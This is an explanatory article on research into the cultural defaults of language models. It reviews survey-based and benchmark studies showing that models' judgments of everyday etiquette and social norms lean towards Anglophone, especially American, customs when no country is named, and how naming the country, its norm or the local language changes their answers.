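# Which Countries' Social Norms Language Models Treat as the Default

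## What is a social norm, and what does it mean for a model to have a default?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer what a user types. People ask these programs for advice on manners, such as whether to tip, what to bring to dinner, or how to turn down an invitation. Good manners differ from country to country, but users often don't say which country they mean. The model's answer must then be based on some idea of what is normal, which researchers call the model's cultural default.

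Suppose a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the host asks a model whether to open it now. This scenario comes from a set of test questions in Arif, Danisman and colleagues' *The Culture Within* (2026). In Indonesia the custom is to wait, according to *Indonesian Culture* in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that describes customs by country. "Open it, your guest will want to see your face" is good advice where guests expect that, but poor advice in Jakarta. "Put it aside for later" has the opposite problem. "Do whatever feels natural" is also wrong for the Indonesian host, because it implies that the choice doesn't matter. To avoid taking a side, the model has to ask where the party is or give the custom for more than one place.

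Societies agree on many norms. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, from funerals to city buses. The societies largely agreed on which behaviours were more acceptable than others, and people in very different places objected to kissing in a job interview for the same reason. A default matters where societies disagree, as in the example of the present.

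### Norms, etiquette and politeness

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from habits: most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did. A private opinion about how people ought to behave is not a norm either. The entry describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they both expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and expect others to think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). The Indonesian host waits to open the gift because she has seen other hosts wait and believes her guests would disapprove if she did not.

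What people do can differ from what they approve of, and what they approve of can differ from what they think others approve of. The encyclopedia cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. It also describes starving hunters among the Ik people who went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. Their effort to avoid sharing was evidence of a sharing norm, but an observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that no such norm existed.

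People usually approve of what is commonly done, though. Across the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation in their survey, Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of .84 between how common people thought a behaviour was and how appropriate they judged it. Norms may shape behaviour, or people may infer that whatever is common is acceptable; the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The correlation makes it hard to test whether a model has learned what people approve of, because a model that had learned only what people usually do would still get most judgments of approval right. Its mistakes would be about common behaviour that people frown on and rare behaviour that they admire.

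Norms also differ in what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts as norms both the rule against theft and the rule about how close to stand to someone in conversation, and notes that scholars dispute how to sort norms into kinds. One rough division is between conventions, in the everyday sense of the word, and contested moral rules. When to open a gift is a convention, since nobody would be worse off if the custom were reversed. Rules about how women must dress or whom a person may love are contested moral rules. They bind some people more tightly than others, many who live under them object, and outsiders may think them wrong, not just different. A model that tells a woman to cover her hair because the local majority expects it is therefore doing more than passing on a custom, as it would be if it told a host to wait before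 opening a present. Its advice favors one side of a question that people in that country may dispute.

The two are hard to separate even in research on mundane behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues' list of behaviours includes kissing and flirting alongside eating and reading the newspaper. To comply with local ethics review, their collaborators dropped the questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and about both kissing and flirting in Kuwait.

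Etiquette is the part of social norms that covers everyday courtesy, such as dining, visiting, greeting and giving gifts. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), which tests models on the customs of 75 countries, sorts the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas under four headings: basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gift-giving. Politeness is showing regard for other people's feelings and standing, above all in how one words things. The two overlap, but a host can follow every rule about presents and still thank the guest rudely. What counts as polite wording also varies between cultures. In Indonesia, according to the Cultural Atlas, speakers often understate a correction to keep the conversation harmonious and spare both sides a loss of face. Someone used to blunter speech might not notice the correction.

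Treating Indonesia as having one set of norms is a simplification. According to Cultural Atlas, Chinese Indonesians may decline a gift two or three times before accepting it, while a guest visiting Hindu Indonesians should not bring leather or alcohol. Researchers mostly work with whole countries because their data are organized by country. A model can therefore match a country's documented norm and still give bad advice to many of the people who live there.

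### Three things called a default

When someone remarks that a model "defaults to" a country, the remark can mean any of three things:

- **Resemblance:** with no country in the prompt, the model's judgments look most like that country's.
- **Accuracy:** when the prompt does name a country, the model gets that one right more often than others.
- **Mention:** the model brings that country up most often.

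A country that dominates the training text need not come first on all of these. They are easy to confuse because one would expect it to. Suppose three invented countries, A, B and C, have known customs on ten questions about manners, each with two possible answers. A model answers the questions once with no country named and once for each country. It also writes 100 short pieces on manners around the world, choosing one of the three countries as the focus of each.

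| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country named: answers that fit the country's customs, out of 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Country named: correct answers, out of 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Pieces built around the country, out of 100 | 20 | 10 | 70 |

A different country scores highest in each row, and each result has a plausible explanation. Writers from A produced most of the training text and took their own customs for granted without labelling them, so the model follows A's customs when the prompt names no country. Naming A makes the model's answers slightly worse, because it then draws on what foreigners write about A, including clichés. B publishes thorough guides for visitors, which the model can reproduce on request, but it seldom mentions B unasked. Travel writers favor C, so the model mentions it constantly, but its answers about C's actual customs are no better than chance.

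The remedies differ too. A user in B is poorly served only when the prompt doesn't mention B, so the model could solve the problem by asking where the user lives. Asking would help a user in C little, because the model doesn't know enough about C to use the answer.

Studies have begun to separate these questions. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) tested separately which cultures OpenAI's GPT-4 knows and which it is aligned with. To test knowledge, the researchers had people from China, India, Iran and the United States rate norms that GPT-4 had drawn from the plots of their countries' films, mixed with norms written by people. To test alignment, they had GPT-4 rate the accuracy of a set of norms, first with no culture mentioned and then in the role of someone from each country, and measured the difference between the two sets of ratings.

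That second procedure compares the model's unprompted judgments with the model's own picture of a country, which may be wrong. A model could closely match its own idea of the United States while differing noticeably from what Americans think. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, therefore compared the answers that four models gave without a country with both the models' estimates for 90 named societies and survey results from those societies. They also checked whether a model given no country produces something like a world average. That is possible on a rating scale, but not in the example of the present, because the host either opens it or waits.

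Accuracy scores need similar care, because a model can score well for a country simply because that country's norms match its default. A model that answered "open it now" for every country would be right wherever that is the custom, without knowing anything about those places in particular. High accuracy for a country is better evidence of knowledge when the right answer there differs from the model's default.

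### Where a model's norms can come from

Developers build a model in stages, and norms can enter at each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer requests. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests paired with good responses. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative responses, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. The pretraining text consists largely of English written by Western web users, as Liu and colleagues note. The model processes this text as one stream without authors' names, so it can learn a custom from Ohio as if it were a fact about people in general. The later stages add the judgment of whoever wrote the example responses and compared the alternatives.

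### Surveys of values, and why they are not surveys of norms

Much of the research on models and culture relies on the World Values Survey, a questionnaire about religion, family, politics and morals conducted around the world in waves since the early 1980s. It asks, for example, whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and whether divorce is acceptable. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a map with two axes. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains that one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free people are of obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The 2023 version covers 111 countries and societies, according to Informationsdienst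 Wissenschaft, a German science news service. The map groups countries into cultural zones, eight in the version that Rao and colleagues used, including English-speaking, Protestant Europe, Confucian and African-Islamic. Countries have kept roughly the same positions relative to one another for four decades, even as growing prosperity moves populations towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

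Values of this kind differ from norms in scope. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz explains in *Understanding values* (2022) that values hold across actions and situations, while norms usually concern specific ones. A host who values consideration for guests could open a present at once, to show pleasure, or wait, so that nobody's gift suffers by comparison. A society's values also don't make its rules equally permissive or strict for all behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues scored societies on how far they put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Societies with high scores were more permissive in general, especially about behaviour that people call vulgar, but they were less tolerant of behaviour that bothers others, such as laughing out loud in a library. Sweden's score, the highest in the study, therefore doesn't imply relaxed rules for everything. People's stated values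 may predict their conduct fairly well, but Liu and colleagues point out that a language model has no consistent persona to connect the two. Its answers to a values questionnaire may therefore reveal little about what it will tell the host with the present.

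## Which society do models' judgments of everyday behaviour resemble?

To learn which society a model's judgments of everyday behaviour resemble, researchers have to ask the model and people in many societies the same questions. Eriksson and colleagues surveyed people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. Each of the survey's 150 scenarios pairs a behaviour, such as crying or using a mobile phone, with a situation, such as being in a library or at a job interview. Participants rated the scenarios on a six-step scale from "extremely inappropriate" (−2.5) to "extremely appropriate" (+2.5), with one point between steps. Each participant rated only some of the scenarios, but a typical scenario received about 54 ratings in each society, and the average of those ratings represents the society's norm.

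In the follow-up study of models, Eriksson and colleagues put the same scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt told the model to imagine that a number of people from a certain society had rated, say, singing on a bus, and to estimate their average rating. The model had to reply with only a number. The researchers asked each question five times and averaged the replies. They explored the data from GPT-5 first, then publicly registered two predictions before querying the other three models.

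### With no society in the prompt

In one condition, the models rated the scenarios without being given a society. Each model's 150 ratings from this condition form what the study calls its unconditioned profile, which serves here as its default. The study compared this default with the same model's profiles for the 90 named societies. The distance between two profiles is the average gap between their ratings of the same scenario, in points on the scale.

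| Model | Closest named society | Distance to that society | Distance to the average of all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Australia | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The United States came second for Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.17. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were among the closest matches throughout.

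The default is clearly not a world average. In three of the models, it is about as far from the average of all 90 profiles as a single named society usually is, and in GPT-5.4 it is further. The United States also does not come first just because its profile is near the middle. A country in the middle of a model's range would be fairly close to any profile, but the United States ranked only between 40th and 81st of the 90 societies in closeness to the average of the others.

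The result is different when the models' defaults are compared with people's actual survey answers. Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how far their answers were from each model's default. The United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model, so 3 to 23 other societies were closer to the default. The default resembles the model's own estimate of American norms. Across the 90 societies, the models' estimates differed from the survey averages by 0.68 to 0.93 points per scenario, at least four times the gap between a model's default and its estimate for the United States.

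Part of the mismatch may arise because the models are too strict overall. All four rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. If their default ratings are also too strict, they will be closer to the surveyed norms of societies stricter than the United States, even if the models rank behaviours in roughly the order Americans would.

The distances in the table are also small. A gap of 0.11 is about a ninth of one step on the response scale, and only 0.01 separates Australia from the United States in Claude's ranking. The models' profiles for different societies are close together, so a slight shift could reorder the nearest few. The evidence for an Anglophone default is therefore firmer than the evidence for a specifically American one. These prompts were also in English, which may suggest an English-speaking public.

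Studies of broad values agree less about which society models resemble. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that, with no country in the prompt, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 answered questionnaires more like people in the United States than people in Japan, Iran, India, France or China. But *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when the prompt asks for the answers of a "typical person", models' answers fall in the Catholic European zone of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The first study can't show whether Italy or Spain would have been closer than the United States, because it compared only six countries, just one of them Anglophone and one European. On etiquette, Arif and colleagues conclude from a test on 75 countries that models treat Anglophone norms as the default.

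### How well models predict American norms

If models treat American norms as the default, it matters how accurately they represent those norms. An earlier study by much the same team, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), suggested that they do this very well. It used ratings from 555 Americans of 555 scenarios, which paired 37 behaviours, from belching to working on a laptop, with 15 situations. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and the models estimated the average American rating. The researchers then scored each person and model by how far their answers fell from the group's average.

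OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than all 555 participants. GPT-5 came closer than 99.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 99.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 98.0%. People could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates, and the models still came closer than at least 96% of participants.

The comparison was not quite even, because the models estimated an average while the people gave their own opinions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with chewing gum in church, but knows that most people do, counts as inaccurate for answering honestly. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are largely reporting what they believe the shared norm to be. That is plausible for many of these scenarios, but not for people who knowingly disagree with the majority. The researchers suggest asking people to predict the average too, which would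 settle the question.

The models' mistakes were also systematic. Americans rated reading in church fairly appropriate, at 6.43 out of 9, while GPT-4.5 rated it 2.73. The researchers suspect that participants had hymns and scripture in mind, while the model treated reading as a private distraction. All four models rated kissing at the movies much more acceptable than Americans did (6.11 to 7.53, against 4.57), perhaps because films and novels often show such kisses but seldom mention the people sitting nearby. When one model overrated a scenario, the others tended to overrate it too, with correlations between their errors of .29 to .60, so a second model is a poor check on the first.

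The advantage over individuals shrinks sharply outside this American sample. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the comparison in all 90 societies, using the same version of GPT-5. On average it beat 55% of a society's respondents, ranging from 5% in its worst society to 94% in its best. GPT-5.4 averaged 46%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 82%. Some of the drop may come from the change of survey. The 90-society samples consist largely of students, who may agree with one another more than a mixed group of adults does, and people whose answers are all close to the average are harder to beat. Still, in the society where GPT-5 scored 5%, nearly everyone in the sample was a better guide to local norms than the model.

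A model can also be highly accurate within one country without knowing much about it, because norms vary far more across situations than across societies, as Eriksson and colleagues found in the survey. A model could learn one list of what people generally frown on, apply it everywhere and do well in each place. The four models' estimates did correlate strongly with the survey across the 150 scenarios within a society, at .83 to .87 on average. Because the American study covered only one country, it can't show whether the models know American norms in particular or only norms that people share generally. Testing that requires comparing societies on the same scenario.

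### Size and pattern

A model can misjudge the differences between societies in two separate ways. Suppose people in three invented societies, P, Q and R, rate singing on a bus, and three models estimate their ratings.

| | P | Q | R | Compression | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | | |
| Model 1 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | .5 |
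| Model 3 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | .5 |

Compression is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation in the survey. Model 1 ranks the societies correctly but halves the differences between them. A traveller from P to R who relied on it would know to sing less but not how much less. Model 2 gets the spread right but ranks Q as the most permissive society instead of P. Model 3 has both faults. Someone who knew about Model 1's fault could correct it by doubling every difference. Doing the same to Model 3 would give Model 2's estimates, which still have the wrong ranking.

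The average size of the errors is a poor guide here. Model 2 is off by two thirds of a point on average, the same as a hypothetical fourth model that answered 0.0 for all three societies and so made no distinction between them.

The real models resemble Model 3, but they follow the pattern less closely. Eriksson and colleagues calculated compression for each of the 150 scenarios. The average was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.47 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The average correlation with the survey across societies was .33 for Gemini, .27 for GPT-5, .24 for GPT-5.4 and .23 for Claude. At a correlation of .3, the estimates account for about a tenth of the variation between societies. Depending on the model, between 49% and 66% of the scenarios had a correlation below .3.

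Random noise in the survey explains little of this. Each scenario had a few dozen respondents, so the survey averages are inexact, which inflates the differences between societies and lowers any correlation with them. Correcting for this noise raised compression only to between 0.47 and 0.54 and the correlations to between .26 and .40. Changing the question made little difference either. On a subset of 30 scenarios, compression stayed between 0.40 and 0.55 when the researchers asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society, or replaced the scale with one from 0 to 100.

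The models understated the differences between countries, but a tendency to avoid extreme ratings doesn't explain this. Within a single society, they spread their ratings over the scenarios 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as respondents did, exaggerating the gap between talking at a party and shouting at a funeral. The researchers can't tell whether the models lack information about particular societies or have it and fail to turn it into ratings of the right size. Better prompts might help if the models have the information, but not if they never learned it.

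Models make similar errors on other questionnaires. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* reports that when a model is told to answer as someone from a given country, its answers move towards that country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map but don't reach it. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* compared OpenAI's GPT models' estimates of the average person's moral values in 48 countries with a survey of 93,198 people. The models overestimated how much people care about preventing harm and underestimated how much they care about purity.

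The models had at least as much trouble with change over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate what people would have answered twenty years earlier, then checked the implied changes against an older survey of 26 societies. Norms had loosened in 56% of the scenarios, so always guessing "looser" would have been right that often. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right in 65% of cases, but the other three models fell below the 56% rate, at 46% to 52%.

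### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The correlations behind these averages varied widely by behaviour. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but at .11 for reading the newspaper and .07 for talking. All four models ranked the behaviours in much the same order.

The models tended to capture the pattern across societies best for behaviours that people call vulgar. Some survey participants had also said whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues compared the share of complaints about vulgarity with how well the model had captured the pattern. They controlled for how much the scenario varied between societies, since more variation gives a model more to predict. Accuracy rose with the share of vulgarity complaints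 in the three models for which they had predicted this in advance, with partial correlations of .48 to .54. Complaints about inconsiderate behaviour did not predict accuracy, and the relationship for senseless behaviour was slightly negative.

One explanation, which the researchers offer tentatively, is that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in sexual and bodily decency than about where one may read a newspaper. The survey suggests another. According to Eriksson and colleagues, whether people find something vulgar depends mostly on the behaviour and hardly on the place. The situation accounted for 9% of the variation for vulgarity, 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. A model can therefore estimate all ten kissing scenarios fairly well from a country's general disapproval of public kissing. To do the same for talking, it would need separate information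 about that country's attitudes to talking on buses, at the movies and at funerals.

A rough idea of which countries are strict isn't enough to judge each behaviour correctly. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that, in the survey, societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies had looser norms about laughing in the park. A model that treated strictness as a single quality, which a country has more or less of, would be right about kissing but wrong about either talking at the movies or laughing in the park.

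The variation does follow a pattern that a model could in principle learn. *Same flavours, different taste buds*, a 2026 paper on the same survey, predicts 88% of the variance in the 150 norms across the 90 societies from three things: how much moral concern a behaviour raises, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind. Most of the variance is between scenarios, which language models also predict well, so the 88% figure is weaker evidence against them than it sounds.

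Models may also describe conservative societies incorrectly despite the good results for kissing and flirting, because a model can rank countries well on decency and still understate how much people in all of them care about it. That would fit the finding that GPT models underestimate concern with purity.

### Developed and less developed countries

To find which society each model knows best, Eriksson and colleagues first removed the model's general strictness or leniency towards each society, leaving only errors about particular scenarios. GPT-5's average error then ranged from 0.60 points in its best society to 1.34 in its worst. Errors were smaller in countries that score higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index (which combines income, education and life expectancy), and this looks like the familiar bias towards rich countries. The correlations between error and index score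 ranged from −.52 to −.77 across the four models.

The models' greater accuracy for developed countries mostly disappears when two properties of a society's norms are taken into account. These properties predicted the models' errors better than development did. The models did worse where the pattern of ratings was atypical, departing from the average of other societies, and better where respondents distinguished sharply between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios. The models overstate that distinction nearly everywhere, so their answers fit best where people draw it sharply, as people in developed countries tend to. After adjusting for both properties, a small advantage for developed countries remained in GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while any advantage in the other two models could be due to chance. But development and sharp distinctions are so closely correlated (.71) that the analysis can't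 cleanly separate their effects.

A breakdown by region gives another reason to doubt that the models know Western societies especially well. The models' overall ranking of scenarios was most accurate for the West and Latin America and least accurate for Africa. GPT-5's correlation with the survey averaged .89 across Western societies and .78 across African ones. A second test measured how much the models recovered of each society's departures from the world average on each scenario, and every model scored highest on Asia. GPT-5 recovered about 38% of the departures in Asian societies and 25% in Western ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 44% and 29%. The estimates for Asia are imprecise, and the "West" in this study includes all of Europe. Even so, much of the models' success in the West seems to come from Western norms matching the judgments the models give for societies in general.

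### Prompts in the local language

The survey's participants had answered in their own languages, but the models had received English prompts, which might not bring out what they had learned from Turkish or Vietnamese text. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies, using the survey's own translations.

Using local languages improved the models a little. Errors fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and correlations across societies rose by .04 to .12. The effect on compression was larger, with between 22% and 69% of the shortfall removed. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most, with its compression going from 0.41 to 0.82. However, its average error fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and its correlation with the survey rose only from .24 to .29. Its answers varied more between societies but matched the real differences only slightly better.

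A prompt in another language can change a model's estimates for reasons unrelated to the country. The word for "inappropriate" may be harsher in one language than in another, or a model may favor different parts of the scale. If each society is asked about in its own language, these quirks look like cultural differences. To check, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in English and in each of the four countries' languages. Claude's estimates were about twice as spread out when each country had its own language as when all the prompts were in English, but they followed the surveyed differences no more closely. The fit did not improve for GPT-5 either. It improved somewhat for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but for all four models the change was no larger than its margin of uncertainty.

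Algeria and Saudi Arabia offer the cleanest test, because participants in both countries filled in the same Arabic questionnaire, so its wording can't explain why their answers differed. A prompt in Arabic also doesn't indicate which of the two countries it concerns, except by naming it. For each scenario, the researchers compared a model's estimate of the difference between the countries with the difference in the survey. A model that recovered the differences in full would score 1. The four models scored between −.02 and .10 in English and between −.19 and .06 in Arabic, so they recovered almost none of the differences in everyday norms between the two countries in either language.

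### How far to trust the comparison

All of these results compare models' judgments with the survey, which has weaknesses. It used convenience samples, meaning that researchers recruited whoever they could reach through email, social media and survey companies, and did not try to match the population. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students, and the average age was 28. If a model's judgments differ from the survey's results for Ethiopia, they could in principle still match the views of Ethiopians in general and differ only from those of the students who took part.

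Eriksson and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out. In 54 societies with enough students, the students' averages were almost identical to those of the whole sample, with a correlation of .98. This is weak evidence, since the whole sample was mostly students. A better test was to ask GPT-5 about "university students" in each society instead of "people". Its estimates changed noticeably, but their correlation with the students' answers rose only from .28 to .30. If the models had been describing the wider population accurately, one would expect the match to improve more when the prompt specified students.

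The samples also match nationally representative surveys fairly well on values. Across the societies covered by both, the correlations were .73 for attitudes to matters such as divorce and abortion, .74 for equality between men and women, and .85 for belief in God. This makes it unlikely that the differences between societies are mostly due to how participants were recruited, though the evidence is indirect because no representative survey of everyday norms exists.

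The size of those differences is less certain. Teams at 125 sites recruited in different ways and used 41 translated questionnaires, and people in some cultures may avoid the ends of a rating scale. Each of these factors could make societies look further apart in the survey than they are, and the correction for random noise would not remove that effect. The true compression could therefore be milder than 0.43 to 0.49. However, these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, or the models' failure with Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the questionnaire was the same.

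The four models are also no longer the newest. The researchers used later models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, to review drafts of the paper but did not test them. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 on size or pattern, but this comparison is loose because the models differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

Finally, the 15 behaviours are a small part of social life. The link between vulgarity and accuracy rests on a handful of them, though for GPT-5 it held when the researchers left out each behaviour in turn. Most are things people do in public places the world over, and none involves presents, greetings or table manners. In those areas, a country's custom may be a specific act that a visitor has to know about, and it is unclear what an error of half a point on a scale would mean. The models also gave only numbers, whereas someone who asks for advice gets sentences, in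 which a model can hedge.

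## Whose customs appear in a model's advice when no country is named?

Arif and colleagues built a benchmark called CultureLens to study advice written in sentences. It has 9,261 records, each based on one norm from the Cultural Atlas's pages on 75 countries. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracted the norms. For each one, it wrote an everyday situation that doesn't name the country, a question about the situation, and two possible answers, only one of which fits the norm. It also wrote sentences that the researchers could add to the prompt to state the country, the norm or a value behind the norm. Only 3,495 records include a value, because many customs, such as which way up to hold a fork, don't clearly express one.

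In one record, a colleague has just presented a project plan with several errors, and the question is how to give feedback. The documented norm for Thailand is to avoid criticising people directly, so the aligned option is to point out the errors indirectly, and the other is to point them out directly. Each model answered in two formats, either choosing between these options or writing its own advice without seeing them. Two other language models then compared the written advice with the documented norm and labelled it aligned, partially aligned or misaligned.

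The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion. For seven of the eight conditions, the table shows what the condition adds to the Thai prompt and the lowest and highest of the three models' scores over all its records. Partially aligned advice doesn't count as aligned.

| Added to the Thai prompt | Correct choice of option | Aligned free advice |
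|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9–77.8% | 40.4–51.9% |
| Country: this takes place in Thailand | 75.6–87.3% | 58.2–74.5% |
| Value: avoiding harm or offence matters | 81.6–94.1% | 60.8–75.1% |
| Norm: people avoid direct criticism | 85.6–97.8% | 76.0–82.4% |
| Country and value | 85.4–95.5% | 75.9–88.8% |
| Country and norm | 93.4–98.3% | 92.6–95.5% |
| Country, value and norm | 94.7–99.5% | 91.8–98.1% |

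The eighth condition names the country but states a false norm, which pushes aligned advice below its level with no information at all.

When the prompt states the norm, it contains the answer, so those rows measure whether a model uses what it reads. Only the country row tests what the model already knows. A stated value identifies what matters in the situation but doesn't fully determine the answer, since someone who cares about not giving offence could still list a colleague's errors openly in a kind tone. Values helped most when the prompt also named the country. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks, and left out the documented expectation of spending free time with family. When the prompt also gave the value behind that norm, Gemma put visiting family first.

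### The default in free advice

With no cultural information in the prompt, the models' advice fitted the documented norm in 64% to 74% of the records from the five Anglophone countries, but in only 38% to 50% of the records from the other 70. The gap was 21.8 percentage points for Llama, 23.6 for Qwen and 26.3 for Gemma. Naming the country reduced it to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. The share of advice that fitted the norm rose by 15.6 to 24.4 points for the other countries, but by only 2.5 to 7.2 points for the Anglophone ones. When the prompt stated a value but no country, the gap was still 20 points or more.

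Arif and colleagues also read 45 of the answers that were wrong for other countries when the prompt named no country. All but one recommended a specific act that conflicted with local custom. The advice was for a man to extend his hand first, for a colleague to use first names and for people in a meeting to fill a silence. It also treated a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional and gave everyone's opinion equal weight regardless of age. These are the customs of an informal, punctual office. A user in a country with other customs would get confident advice with no indication that it depends on the country.

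The comparison sets five countries against the average of 70 very different ones, so it shows that the default fits Anglophone customs better than customs elsewhere on average. It could still fit some of the 70 just as well. First names, punctuality and equal say, for example, might suit a Dutch office as much as an Australian one. When the prompt names the country, the model no longer has to infer it, so the remaining gap of 7 to 9 points reflects how much the model has learned about the customs there and how readily it applies them.

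All three models are small by current standards, and larger ones might do better. The researchers chose them because studying a model's internal states requires open access to it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers to English prompts that stated a cultural context with answers to local-language prompts that didn't, and found that the lack of context seemed to hurt smaller models' answers more. But larger models still have the default. The four commercial models in the 90-society study also gave ratings of behaviour close to those they predicted people in Anglophone countries would give. The CultureLens prompts were also all in English, so a Thai user who asks in Thai might get different advice.

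### An earlier test with film plots

Liu and colleagues looked for a default in GPT-4o, a version of GPT-4, using 20 film plots each from China, India, Iran and the United States. People from each country wrote rules of thumb based on their own country's plots, in the form "It is unethical to…". GPT-4o wrote rules from the same plots, with and without an instruction to answer as someone from that country.

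Raters from those countries scored the model's rules at least 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy, about as high as rules written by people, though slightly lower for China. But they found the model's rules less specific to their culture than the human-written ones. A rule that holds almost everywhere is accurate in Iran without showing any knowledge of Iran, so the high accuracy scores are weak evidence of the model's knowledge of these cultures. Prompting the model to answer as someone from the country made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already revealed the setting.

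The researchers had the model rate 20 rules from each country, 30 times with no culture mentioned and 30 times in each country's role. They compared the sets of ratings using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets have the same distribution and rises as the distributions differ more. The ratings given with no culture mentioned were closest to those given in the American role, with an average divergence of 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the Iranian role, 0.24 for the Indian and 0.33 for the Chinese.

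These distances depend on how well the model plays each role. When the prompt mentioned no culture, the model mostly agreed with the rule that it is bad to work all the time. In its Chinese role it mostly disagreed, while actual Chinese raters agreed moderately. Some of the measured distance to China therefore comes from the model stereotyping Chinese views. The study also included only one Anglophone country, so its results would look much the same whether the default was American or more broadly Anglophone.

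### How far a country's name moves the model

Arif and colleagues searched for the default inside the models as well. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. The researchers recorded the list at the very end of the prompt, just before the answer begins, at a layer roughly halfway through the model. They called this list the model's state. For each record they compared the state when the prompt named the country with the state when it didn't:

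shift size = length of (state with country − state without country) ÷ length of state without country

Suppose a state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and naming the country changed it to (3, 6). The difference, (0, 2), has a length of 2, and the original state has a length of 5, so the shift size is 2/5, or 0.4. Real states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

If a model already treats an unlabelled situation as American, telling it that the situation takes place in the United States should change little. The United States did have the smallest average shift of all 75 countries in all three models. Its shift was 52% of the average for non-Anglophone countries in Llama, 54% in Gemma and 73% in Qwen. Canada and the United Kingdom were among the four smallest in every model. Australia ranked between 4th and 10th, and New Zealand ranked 5th in Llama but 31st in Gemma. These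 results point to the United States more specifically than the models' advice does, and they suggest that the Anglophone countries don't share the default equally.

Across the 75 countries, the more naming a country shifted a model's advice, the more the advice improved. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the countries on the two measures, was .56 for Llama, .49 for Gemma and .65 for Qwen. Without the handful of rich English-speaking countries, it was still .46, .40 and .59, so they don't account for the pattern.

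The correlation links the internal measure to something users would notice, so the shifts are unlikely to be noise. But it doesn't show that a larger shift causes better advice, because the researchers did not change the size of the shift and observe how the answers changed. Shift size also measures only how far the state moves, and a country's name could move it a long way towards a mistaken picture of that country. Even the highest correlation, .65, accounts for less than half of the variation in the countries' ranks.

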